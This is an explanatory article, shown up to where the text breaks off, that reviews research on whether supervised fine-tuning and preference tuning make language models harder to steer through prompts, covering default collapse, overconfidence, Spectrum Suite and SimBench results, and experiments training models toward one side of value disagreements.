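# Does preference tuning make language models harder to steer afterward?

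## What post-training changes and what it means to steer a model

Developers build a modern language model in two phases. First they train a neural network to predict text, using trillions of words from web pages, books and code, which produces a *base model*. Then they train it to work as an assistant, using example responses, judgments of which of two responses is better, and tasks whose answers a program can check. This second phase is called *post-training*, and it produces a *tuned model*. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on tuned models.

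Tuned models follow requests far better than base models do. Yet several research groups have found them worse at picking up an unfamiliar point of view from the prompt, attaching accurate probabilities to answers, and producing the full range of acceptable answers. The main suspected cause is *preference tuning*, the part of post-training that uses judgments about which of two responses is better. If preference tuning sets a model's habits so firmly that later requests have less effect, developers would lose some of the control they adopted it to gain.

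### How each training stage moves the probabilities

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Software samples a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the response is complete.

The prompt "Where in Europe should we go for a long weekend?" has dozens of reasonable answers, including Lisbon, Rome and Kraków. A base model may not give any of them, because the question could be the first post in a forum thread, in which case a likely continuation is more detail about the trip. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives a real example. Prompted with "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model,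 named Bush in a full sentence, added the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

Base training minimizes *log loss*. For each token, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 3.0 for 5% and 4.6 for 1%, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Kasy (2027) points out in *Foundations of machine learning* that log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that predicting the true frequencies gives the lowest average penalty. If 30% of the texts that contain the travel question go on to recommend Rome, the model does best by giving Rome 30%, whether or not Rome is the best city.

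*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) keeps the log loss but trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, and only the response tokens count toward the loss. If the people writing the responses recommend Rome half the time, the target probability for Rome is one half. SFT therefore trains the model to match the spread of answers in the demonstrations, with no inherent preference for a single answer. A few dozen contractors, or one stronger model writing all the examples, will probably cover fewer cities than the web does. This is why *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) treats any comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning as ill-defined until someone specifies where the demonstrations came from.

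Preference tuning has a different target, which in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the highest possible score from a *reward model*. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit the reward model to those comparisons. The gap between two scores represents the chance that a person prefers one response to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means about 73%. If Lisbon scores 2.1 and Rome 2.0, a model that only maximizes its score should always recommend Lisbon, although people barely prefer it.

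Developers restrain this with a *KL penalty*. For each response that the model produces in training, they compare its current probability with its probability under a reference model, usually the SFT model, and subtract an amount from the response's score that grows with the ratio. If training has raised the probability of Lisbon from 20% to 80%, for example, the penalty lowers the score each time the model answers Lisbon. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the text it learned from, and without a restraint the language model can collapse onto one high-scoring answer. The penalty weakens the pull toward high-scoring answers but doesn't remove it, since the ideal solution still multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score from the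 reward model.

Their own method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one, and makes the largest updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Some of the narrowing is deliberate. Rafailov and colleagues reasonably want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe without asserting it in half of its answers. But the same training procedure also applies to answers that are not misconceptions, such as a long weekend in Rome.

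The remaining stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), replaces the human judge with a check, such as a unit test or a known answer to a math problem. The travel question has no such check, but a request for a European city with six letters does. Lisbon, Athens and Prague all earn the full reward, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer one of them or to keep producing all three. RLVR also seems to change next-token probabilities less than SFT does. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, RLVR shifted them substantially at only a small share of positions, while SFT shifted them across the entire response.

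### Ways to steer a finished model

Most steering happens in the prompt, and different kinds of prompt require different things of the model. A traveler can give an instruction ("somewhere cheap, by the sea"), which states the target directly. They can list five past trips with a rating for each, from which the model has to infer their taste. They can supply a fact, such as that the airport in Lisbon is closed that weekend, which may contradict what the model learned in training. Or they can assign a persona ("answer as a retired railway engineer who refuses to fly"), which implies answers to many questions the traveler hasn't asked.

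*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes two uses of the prompt. In *capability elicitation*, examples bring out a skill the model already has, as when it sees two English sentences with their French translations and then translates a third. *In-context steerability* is needed when the prompt carries information the model could not have had, such as one person's ratings of five trips, and the model must let that information override its prior expectations. To do this, the model has to consider many possible travelers and shift its probabilities among them as it reads each rating. A model could be excellent at translating from examples and still lack this ability, for instance by recommending Lisbon to someone who has given every coastal city one star.

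Researchers can also steer a model without changing its input text. In *activation steering*, they record the model's internal activations on two contrasting sets of answers, take the difference as a vector, and add that vector to the activations while the model runs. Developers can instead train the model further, which changes its weights.

A model can be hard to steer with one of these methods and easy to steer with another, so calling a model "hard to steer" means little without specifying the method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers typical of one US party or the other and then tried to flip the answers. One group of models had first learned Republican majority answers, then returned to neutral over two more training stages. In this group, an instruction to choose the other party's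 answer flipped about 1% of the answers it could have flipped, an activation vector flipped 3%, and further fine-tuning flipped 84%.

### A narrow default can still be steerable

A model's *default* is what it answers when nobody asks for anything in particular. Defaults are easy to measure, but they don't by themselves show how steerable a model is. Three imaginary models, with invented probabilities, can illustrate this when they all get the travel question.

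| Added request | Broad model | Narrow model | Stuck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lisbon 25%, Rome 25%, Kraków 25%, other cities 25% | Lisbon 97%, other cities 3% | Lisbon 97%, other cities 3% |
| "Somewhere in Poland" | Kraków 80%, other Polish cities 20% | Kraków 80%, other Polish cities 20% | Lisbon 60%, Kraków 40% |

The narrow model and the stuck model look identical when the prompt makes no request, but the narrow model follows requests just as well as the broad model. The narrow model has undergone *default collapse*, in which answers concentrate on one option when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. Only the stuck model has a *steerability loss*, a decline in how well explicit requests work. A study that samples answers to open questions and finds them monotonous has shown only default collapse.

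Default collapse still hurts people who want ideas, though not those who already have a city such as Kraków in mind. The range of valid answers a model offers is its *coverage*, which Sorensen and colleagues measure by sampling 100 responses to a prompt and counting the distinct valid ones. The broad model might return twenty or thirty cities, and the narrow model about four. They distinguish coverage from *distributional alignment*, which means matching a specified target. For example, if 40% of travelers in a survey favor Rome, the model should answer Rome 40% of the time.

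*Calibration* is different again, because it needs answers that can be right or wrong. When a well-calibrated model assigns answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. We can score a forecast of which city a particular traveler will pick this way, but not the answer "Lisbon" on its own.

These concepts are easy to confuse when a model makes that kind of forecast, because log loss is both a training objective and a test score. Suppose a traveler picks the coast on 60% of trips and the mountains on 40%. After seeing a long list of past trips, one model gives the coast a 60% probability and another gives it 99%. Both have picked up the preference, and their top guess is right 60% of the time. But the average log loss is 0.67 for the first and 1.85 for the second. When a tuned model has a worse log loss than its base model on a steering task, it may have ignored the examples,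 or it may have followed them but made overconfident predictions. Measuring accuracy alongside log loss helps distinguish these two cases.

### InstructGPT

Developers adopted preference tuning to gain control over language models, so it would be odd if it simply made them harder to steer. Rafailov and colleagues open their paper with how hard base models are to control, and present tuning on human preferences as the existing way of "gaining such steerability".

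The main example is InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, which OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and compared responses. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, trained a reward model on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 more, with a KL penalty for diverging from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

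Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. For a fairer comparison, the team also tested GPT-3 with a prefix of examples that prompted it to follow instructions. Two researchers had each spent an hour competing to find the best prefix. Raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

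Preference ratings don't measure steering, and raters would choose some responses in those comparisons just for being polite and well formatted. Other results are more direct evidence of steering. InstructGPT models more often obeyed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. When told to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, they tended to be truthful and uninformative, while GPT-3 was more likely to say something false. When asked to be respectful, they produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the models were "easier to control".

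Raters also scored each stage separately, a comparison few later studies include. They rated GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with the prefix, the SFT model, and then the models further trained with reinforcement learning. So preference tuning improved ratings beyond what SFT achieved.

InstructGPT's scores fell on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. They did not test the abilities now in dispute. Their prompts were mostly everyday requests from OpenAI's customers, and they left for later work how the models perform where people disagree about what the model should do. A model can get much better at following instructions like "two paragraphs or less" while getting worse at inferring an unusual person's taste from five examples. InstructGPT therefore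 rules out the idea that preference tuning makes models harder to steer in every way, but it does not rule out this narrower problem.

### The attribution problem

Most of the evidence that preference tuning makes models harder to steer comes from comparing a base model with the tuned model that the same developer released. Sorensen and colleagues do this for Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The difference between the two models reflects all the training in between, and there is usually a lot of it. The Olmo 3 Instruct models, for example, went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). If an Instruct model adapts to examples less well than its base, any of those stages might be responsible, so blaming preference tuning in particular is a guess.

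Olmo's developers publish the model after each stage, which most developers do not, and researchers have used these checkpoints to look for the stage responsible. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the stage with the larger effect differed by model size. A measure of output spread on a story-writing task fell by 42.3% at SFT and 20.5% at DPO in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, but by 14.9% at SFT and 25.6% at DPO in the 13-billion-parameter model. Post-training also made the 7-billion-parameter model better at recalling information from its prompt, and nearly all of that improvement came with SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that the base model failed to recall the information 194 times in 400, compared with 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR.

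Even comparing checkpoints from before and after DPO does not isolate the effect of the method, because the training data changes along with the objective. The effect also depends on the model DPO is applied to. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), models with the same accuracy but different training histories responded very differently to the same later reinforcement learning.

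The cleaner design starts from one base model and deliberately varies the training stages. Liu and colleagues compared five sequences: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Experiments like this can separate the effect of a stage from what the model inherited. The setup is less realistic, though, because the main runs used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained them on multiple-choice survey questions.

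The base model is also an unreliable baseline. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into the late stages of base training to prepare the model for post-training. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, doubts whether a "true base model" with minimal step-by-step reasoning ability still exists, in public or inside the labs. Comparing a post-trained model with its base model could therefore miss changes that had already happened during base training.

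Post-training has also changed since the 2022 recipe. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) presents estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. In some current recipes, developers tune many specialist models separately and then train one final model on the specialists' outputs and feedback. A model built this way may have no checkpoint from just before preference tuning to compare it with.

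## Base and tuned models compared on learning from examples in the prompt

Much of the evidence that tuned models learn less from examples comes from *Spectrum Suite*, a collection of more than 90 tasks that Sorensen and colleagues built from over 40 data sources. They released it in October 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

Many of the tasks follow one person through a series of judgments, such as film ratings on Netflix, votes in an online town hall, or decisions about whether a remark is sarcastic. Others require more items of the same kind, such as haiku, or draws from a random process, such as a biased coin. Most of the tasks test in-context steerability. Sorensen and colleagues ran them all on the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

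### Predicting a person's next survey answer

One task uses the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs and circumstances. The prompt opens with the description "response ~ question + options", which gives no information about the respondent. It then lists questions with their options and one respondent's answers. In a sample prompt, the respondent belongs to no consumer organization or sports club, considers good manners important in children, has no confidence at all in the press, and worries a good deal about a terrorist attack.

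The next question is how happy the person feels. The model assigns a probability to each option, and the person's real answer is "not very happy". The model gets an accuracy point if it gave that answer the highest probability. Its log loss depends on the probability it gave that answer; a probability of 20% would give a loss of 1.61. The real answer is then added to the prompt, and the model predicts the next answer.

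This continues until the prompt holds up to 21 earlier answers, and the final scores are averages over all these steps. Some answers are more informative than others. Later in the same prompt, for example, the respondent's ethnic group carries the country code for Serbia and their mother's schooling is in Serbian, so a model could start to shift its predictions toward typical Serbian answers.

A bare list of examples might put tuned models at a disadvantage, because developers train them on conversations. Sorensen and colleagues therefore tried each tuned model with the base model's plain format and with two chat formats, and kept whichever worked best. Llama did best with the plain format. Gemma and Qwen did best with a long chat prompt that included a note that the answers might come from a random process and an instruction to preserve the randomness. Qwen can reason in writing before it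 answers, but the prompts left that part empty, so the results don't show whether reasoning about the person would have helped.

### Steering tasks and capability tasks

On tasks with a fixed set of answers, tuning significantly lowered accuracy about five times as often as it raised it. Each comparison counted in the table is between a base model and its tuned version on one task.

| Tasks and measure | Worse after tuning | No significant difference | Better after tuning |
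|---|---|---|---|
| Steering tasks, accuracy | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Steering tasks, loss, Gemma and Qwen | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering tasks, loss, Llama | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Free-text tasks, loss | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Capability tasks, accuracy | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The paper reports 76 accuracy comparisons on steering tasks, but its three counts add up to 75, the expected total for 25 tasks in three model families. It also reports 24 capability comparisons, but those counts add up to 23.

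Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot response a particular person would prefer. Preference tuning trains models on very similar judgments, so the tuned models may have improved by learning what people generally like, without getting better at inferring that person's own preferences.

The capability tasks were eight standard benchmarks, including school science questions, reading comprehension and judging whether a film review is positive. These also put examples in the prompt, but tuning mostly helped or made no difference. Sorensen and colleagues conclude that tuned models can still use examples to bring out what they know, and struggle only when examples must change what they expect.

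The contrast is real, but it supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. A tuned model can already tell a positive review from a negative one, so it could score well without using the examples. High accuracy on these benchmarks therefore shows that the skill survived tuning, but doesn't show that the model still learns from the examples.

In one free-text task, the prompt contains up to two opinions that a person wrote, and the model predicts the wording of the next. Gemma's average loss rises from 164 to 203 after tuning. The loss covers every word, so it would also rise if the tuned model had a polished style of its own and gave a low probability to the way ordinary people write, however well it had inferred the person's views.

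### Overconfidence or unused examples?

Sorensen and colleagues report complete scores for five multiple-choice tasks that they set aside to test their own training method. The Gemma and Llama results below list the base model's score before each arrow and the tuned model's score after it.

| Task | Gemma accuracy (%) | Gemma loss | Llama accuracy (%) | Llama loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey answers | 42.1 → 40.4 | 1.50 → 4.10 | 41.6 → 39.4 | 1.57 → 1.76 |
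| Agreement with UK policy statements | 24.4 → 22.4 | 2.50 → 10.5 | 20.2 → 19.0 | 2.58 → 2.74 |
| Whether a number belongs to a set | 64.3 → 65.6 | 0.71 → 1.80 | 62.5 → 67.5 | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Preferred chatbot response | 38.0 → 44.6 | 1.62 → 4.94 | 36.0 → 39.5 | 1.76 → 1.77 |
| Preferred flight | 41.2 → 40.6 | 1.32 → 4.06 | 42.0 → 40.2 | 1.45 → 1.41 |

On the World Values Survey, tuning lowers Gemma's accuracy by less than two points but nearly triples its loss. These losses mean that base Gemma typically gave the person's real answer a probability of about 22%, while tuned Gemma gave it less than 2%.

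Failing to use the examples can't explain tuned Gemma's loss of 4.10. Most of the survey questions have six or eight options, counting codes such as "no answer". A model that had learned nothing about the respondent and spread its probability evenly over eight options would have a loss of only 2.08, so tuned Gemma must have been confidently wrong. It missed about 60% of the answers. If its correct guesses added nothing to the loss, the misses would average almost 7, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.1% for the person's actual answer.

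The other tasks show the same pattern. Averaged over all five tasks and all three model families, accuracy is 42.6% for the base models and 42.7% for the tuned ones. Almost all of the measured harm on these tasks is therefore overconfidence, which also appears in the paper's separate calibration scores. Overconfidence can't fully explain the results across the wider suite, where accuracy fell significantly in 35 comparisons, because it doesn't change which answer a model ranks highest.

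Equal accuracy doesn't prove that tuned models use the examples as well as base models do. Most people don't belong to a consumer organization, for example, so a model can often predict that answer correctly without any information about the respondent. The scores also average over prompts with few examples and prompts with many, so a model that improved with each added answer could have the same average as one that started out more accurate and didn't improve.

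The flight task gives some evidence that some models learn nothing from examples in the prompt. A traveler repeatedly chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and the model has to predict the next choice. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?* (Qiu et al., 2024) describes an earlier experiment with this kind of task, in which tuned Gemma 2 models did no better as they saw more of a traveler's choices. They also fell well short of an ideal Bayesian model, which updates its estimate of the traveler's preferences by the right amount after each choice. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models often rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

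But tuning may not be responsible for that failure, because the base models had little ability to lose. Spectrum Suite takes its flight data from a follow-up by Qiu and colleagues (2025), *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and the base models do poorly on it too. They pick the right flight 41% to 44% of the time, compared with 40% to 41% for the tuned models and 33% for random guessing. Every base model also has a higher loss than the 1.10 it would get by giving each flight a probability of one third.

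Overconfidence can even come from giving the examples too much weight. In *BayesBench* (2026), which measures how models revise their predictions as evidence arrives, larger models sometimes moved their predictions toward the extremes after a series of coin flips, when the correct Bayesian estimate was still moderate.

Researchers could help separate the two problems by flattening the tuned model's probabilities until its confidence matched its accuracy, which would leave the ranking of the answers unchanged. Any remaining gap in loss would reflect information about the person that the tuned model had failed to extract. The paper does not report this correction for these tasks.

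Overconfidence is still a practical problem. Sorensen and colleagues point out that an AI agent should act on its own when it is justifiably sure what the user wants, and ask when it isn't. An agent that assigns 99% probability to a wrong guess will act on that guess without asking.

### Matching the answers of a whole group

Another set of tasks gives the model no examples. The prompt describes a group and asks a question, and the researchers compare the probability the model gives each answer with the share of real respondents who chose it. One prompt tells the model it is a random survey respondent and a Democrat, then asks how likely it is to read Paul Murray's novel *The Bee Sting*. In the survey data, 45% answered very unlikely, 30% somewhat unlikely, 15% somewhat likely and 10% very likely.

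The measure of distance is *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. Call the survey's distribution P, the model's distribution Q, and their average M. For P, take the logarithm of the ratio between P and M for each answer, and average these logarithms using the probabilities in P as weights. Do the same for Q, using its own probabilities as weights. The divergence is the mean of the two results:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

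It is zero when the distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, reaches its maximum of 0.69 when they have no answers in common. For the novel, a model that always gave the most common answer, "very unlikely", would score 0.24, while a model that gave each option 25% would score only 0.04.

Tuning increased the divergence in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on draws from an urn of colored balls, though the paper's text describes the increase as universal.

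| Target distribution | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | 0.126 → 0.347 | 0.093 → 0.405 | 0.087 → 0.131 |
| Film ratings, good or bad | 0.032 → 0.134 | 0.028 → 0.122 | 0.035 → 0.086 |
| Interest in a book | 0.063 → 0.328 | 0.088 → 0.344 | 0.061 → 0.247 |
| National opinion surveys | 0.094 → 0.270 | 0.088 → 0.274 | 0.108 → 0.163 |
| Balls drawn from an urn | 0.071 → 0.185 | 0.059 → 0.198 | 0.124 → 0.086 |
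| UK policy questions | 0.147 → 0.436 | 0.127 → 0.434 | 0.155 → 0.242 |
| Whether a number belongs to a set | 0.049 → 0.138 | 0.043 → 0.131 | 0.060 → 0.094 |

These scores favor the base models in two ways. Base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, compared with over 90% for tuned models, and the researchers discarded the probability on invalid answers before comparing distributions. A model can also get a low divergence without knowing much about the group, as the even guess about the novel shows, so base models may come out ahead partly because their predictions are vague.

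*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used a score that accounts for vagueness, where 100 is a perfect match with human answers and 0 is no better than an even guess. Of the 45 models tested, the best base model scored only 15.9.

They read the probabilities directly for base models, as Sorensen and colleagues did, but asked tuned models to write down what percentage of the group would choose each option, because tuned models did much better this way. With these methods, tuned models with more than 10 billion parameters usually beat their base versions. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, scored 13.3 before tuning and 27.6 after. Some smaller tuned models did very badly, including the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which scored −21.4.

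A large tuned model can often describe how opinion divides within a group, although its answers cluster on one option when it responds as a member of that group. A researcher who wants to estimate public opinion can therefore ask for percentages instead of sampling a thousand simulated respondents, which will show far too much agreement.

Asking for percentages doesn't fully remove the problem. Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them where people were most evenly divided. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning adds 6.5 points directly, probably through better instruction following, and subtracts 1.7 by narrowing the distribution. They inferred this split statistically from existing models, so confirming it would require varying the narrowness while holding the rest of the training fixed.

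### Why Llama loses less

Tuning affected steering differently across the three families, so learning to follow instructions doesn't fully explain why steering got worse. Tuned Llama and tuned Gemma score similarly on the instruction-following test IFEval, at 79% and 81%, but tuning raised Gemma's loss on all 25 steering tasks with fixed answers and Llama's on only 11.

Base Qwen also counts against the idea that models must get worse at learning from examples as they get better at following instructions. It scores 73% on IFEval, far above base Gemma's 44%, which suggests that its developers included instruction data in base training. Yet it has a lower loss than tuned Qwen on all 25 tasks.

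Llama's advantage likely comes from its post-training recipe. The choice of prompt can't explain it, since Gemma and Qwen would have done worse with the plain format that Llama used. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare chat responses, tuned Gemma scores 54 and tuned Qwen 63, but tuned Llama only 25. Perhaps optimizing heavily for responses that people like causes the harm. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) also finds that models lose more steerability under more training pressure. But this comparison covers only three model families, which also differ in size and base training.

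### Possible causes

Sorensen and colleagues suggest several causes but do not test them. One is that tuning gives models such strong prior expectations that examples can't override them. A model with a firm style of its own would then be hard to steer toward another chatbot's style, and Gemma's results fit this idea. Given up to five of the other chatbot's responses, base Gemma predicted the next one with a loss of 125, and tuned Gemma with a loss of 259.

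Older experiments with *flipped labels* give more direct support. Researchers show a model examples with the labels reversed, such as positive film reviews marked "negative", and check whether it reverses the next label too. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that large models could do this. Instruction tuning made models better at learning labels from examples, but it increased their reliance on the labels' ordinary meaning even more. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), every dataset showed instruction-tuned models failing to follow flipped labels. Further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability.

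A model that fails this test gives the wrong answer, so the problem is more than overconfidence. Instruction tuning trains models on example responses, not preference judgments, so preference tuning can't be the only cause.

Another suggestion is that developers train too heavily on tasks with one correct answer. A side experiment in the paper partly tests this by fine-tuning the base models on 3,900 sequences drawn only from single-answer benchmarks. This lowered average loss on the held-out multiple-choice tasks by about 13%, whereas the released tuned models had more than twice the base models' loss. Average divergence from the target distributions rose from 0.083 to 0.111, compared with 0.228 for the released tuned models. A small amount of single-answer data therefore does little harm when the training only imitates correct answers. Real post-training uses far more data and usually adds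 reinforcement learning, which could have a different effect.

The paper also mentions overfitting to particular benchmarks but gives no evidence for or against it. It proposes that the distributions are narrow because reinforcement learning and DPO push a model toward whichever answer earns the highest reward. Sorensen and colleagues recommend running the same tasks on checkpoints saved after SFT and after reinforcement learning. If the reward explanation is right, most of the narrowing should appear at the later checkpoint.

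## Training a model toward one side of a value disagreement

Comparisons between released models can't isolate the cause of a steering problem. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Jessica Dierking, Itai Shapira and Niclas Boehmer trained models to favor one side of a disagreement about values while keeping the rest of the setup fixed. Throughout training, they tested whether the models would still take the other side when told to.

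### Twelve models for six disagreements

The questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students reviewed them. Each question belongs to one of six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to describe how national cultures differ. Its two options represent opposite ends, or *poles*, of that dimension.

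| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Equal voice, questioning authority | Deference to leaders |
| Individualism | Loyalty to the group | Personal choice |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Flexibility | Structure and predictability |
| Achievement | Cooperation and quality of life | Competition and success |
| Long-term orientation | Tradition and near-term benefits | Persistence for future benefits |
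| Indulgence | Restraint | Freedom to enjoy life |

Both options are reasonable, so a model that won't recommend an open itinerary on request isn't protecting anyone from a bad answer.

Dierking and colleagues used 1,417 questions for training and 1,536 for testing. The test set includes all 826 questions about work and family, two topics they kept out of training. The other 710 are new questions on the five topics used in training.

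They trained a separate model toward each pole of each dimension. A typical setup took twelve runs, each with 219 to 254 training questions. For example, one model learned to favor fixed itineraries and another learned to favor open ones. Averaging the two cancels out the model's initial preference.

SFT trained the model to answer with the target pole's option. With DPO and RLHF, that option was normally the preferred response in each pair. The team ran SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They ran DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF only on Llama 3.1.

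They also varied the strength of the training. They trained every model for up to three passes through the data and tested saved versions along the way. In DPO and RLHF they varied the strength of the KL penalty, using a number β that is larger when the penalty is weaker. (Rafailov and colleagues use β for the strength of the penalty, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.) In some RLHF runs they flipped the preference on 25% or 45% of the training questions to imitate annotators who disagree.

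Each test question was asked with a neutral prompt and with each of two opposing steering prompts. A steering prompt contains a principle, such as preferring clarity and predictability, and an instruction to follow it without exception. The model passes a question only if it picks the matching option under both steering prompts. A model whose answers didn't change with the instructions would score 0%, and random guessing would score about 25%.

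### What the training did to steering

Before training, Llama 3.1 followed both instructions on 88% of the test questions. That share fell to 27% after the first 48 updates, each based on a single question, and to 0.9% by the end of SFT. Under the neutral prompt, the trained model chose the trained pole on nearly every question. All twelve models showed the same pattern, including those that started out favoring the opposite pole.

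The loss extended to topics outside the training set. Steerability ended at about 1% on work and family questions, compared with 0.5% on new questions from the trained topics. A model trained on travel and education had apparently learned a general preference, such as one for structure, and applied it to family life too.

SFT alone caused this kind of damage, so preference tuning isn't necessary for it. All three methods here used a training signal that always favored the same side.

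The models appear easier to steer when they answer in their own words. Dierking and colleagues removed the two options, asked for a view in a few sentences, and had GPT-5.6-Luna rate each answer on a seven-point scale. A score of 4 is neutral. A score of 7 means full agreement with the trained pole for the neutral prompt, and with the opposite pole for the steering prompt in the table, which requests that pole.

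| SFT updates on Llama 3.1 | Follows both instructions, multiple choice | Free-form default | Free-form answer when told to take the opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

After 1,314 updates, the models picked the trained option under both instructions on almost every multiple-choice question. Their written answers still leaned toward the opposite side when instructed to, though by the end this lean was about half its original size. The 0.9% figure overstates how hard these models would be to steer in an ordinary conversation. But the training contained no free-form answers, so losing half the effect of an instruction on them is still a substantial side effect. GPT-4.1 mini remained steerable for longer. In a sample of 75 answers from each saved version, free-form steering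 stayed strong until the last two versions.

The DPO runs give the clearest evidence on the KL penalty. The default collapsed almost completely at every β tested, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5, the strongest penalty, and fell below 25% at β = 20, the weakest.

The RLHF runs are harder to interpret. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell at every penalty strength β, and fell faster when the penalty was weaker. In free-form answers, the effect of the penalty was nearly the reverse. The average steering score ended at 4.31 with β = 10 and at 5.38 with β = 1,000, so some of the models with the strongest penalties finished as the least steerable.

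The training setup probably contributed to this by letting probability drift away from the answer letters A and B. Llama put more than 90% of its probability on those letters before training but only 13% after training with β = 10, and the judge rejected 31% of the free-form answers as malformed. The team calculated both the reward and the KL penalty from the relative probabilities of the two options, so nothing in the objective stopped probability from moving to unrelated text. Ordinary RLHF would discourage this drift because it penalizes changes to whole responses. These runs are therefore weaker evidence about real RLHF than the DPO runs are about real DPO.

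Some of the SFT models drifted in the same way, but that doesn't explain their loss of steerability. Six SFT models still put at least 80% of their probability on the two letters, yet none of these followed both instructions on more than 0.9% of questions.

The team repeated the SFT experiment with survey data from the Pew Research Center, using questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree. On political questions, where the groups were very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, steerability fell from 46% to 31%. On religious questions, where the groups were atheists and Protestants, it fell from 42% to 32%, although that test had only 50 questions. These losses are much smaller than those on CDEval, partly because Llama was already bad at the task before the training.

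### Can't or won't?

A model that fails to follow an instruction might be unable to work out which option the instruction calls for, or it might identify that option and choose the other one anyway. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures.

To separate "can't" failures from "won't" failures, researchers gave the model a principle, a question and both options, and asked only which option matched the principle. The prompt stressed that the model's own preference was irrelevant. A question counts as *recognized* if the model finds the matching option for both poles of the value disagreement. A steering failure is a "won't" failure if the question is recognized and a "can't" failure if it isn't.

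During SFT on Llama, the model's recognition of the matching answer fell from 76% to 11% as steerability also fell. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognize the matching answer. "Won't" failures, where it recognized the answer but didn't give it, were less common. The team concludes that steerability loss mostly accompanies a loss of recognition.

That is a fair description of the CDEval scores, but two results give reason to doubt that the models had lost the ability to tell the two sides apart. Untrained Llama followed both instructions on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%, so a model doesn't have to pass that test to follow an instruction. On the Pew political questions, training raised recognition from 13% to 33% while steerability fell.

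The recognition test also ends in a choice between the same two options as in training. A model with a strong habit of picking the structured option could pick it here too, regardless of what it had retained about the principle. The free-form answers suggest that the models had retained quite a lot, since they could still argue for the opposite side. So "can't" may often mean that a habit prevents the model from using what it learned earlier.

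### Recognition training

If failed recognition and failed steering are linked, restoring recognition might also restore steering. To test this, Dierking and colleagues trained the twelve final Llama models from the SFT experiment on correctly answered recognition questions covering both poles, without any steering prompts.

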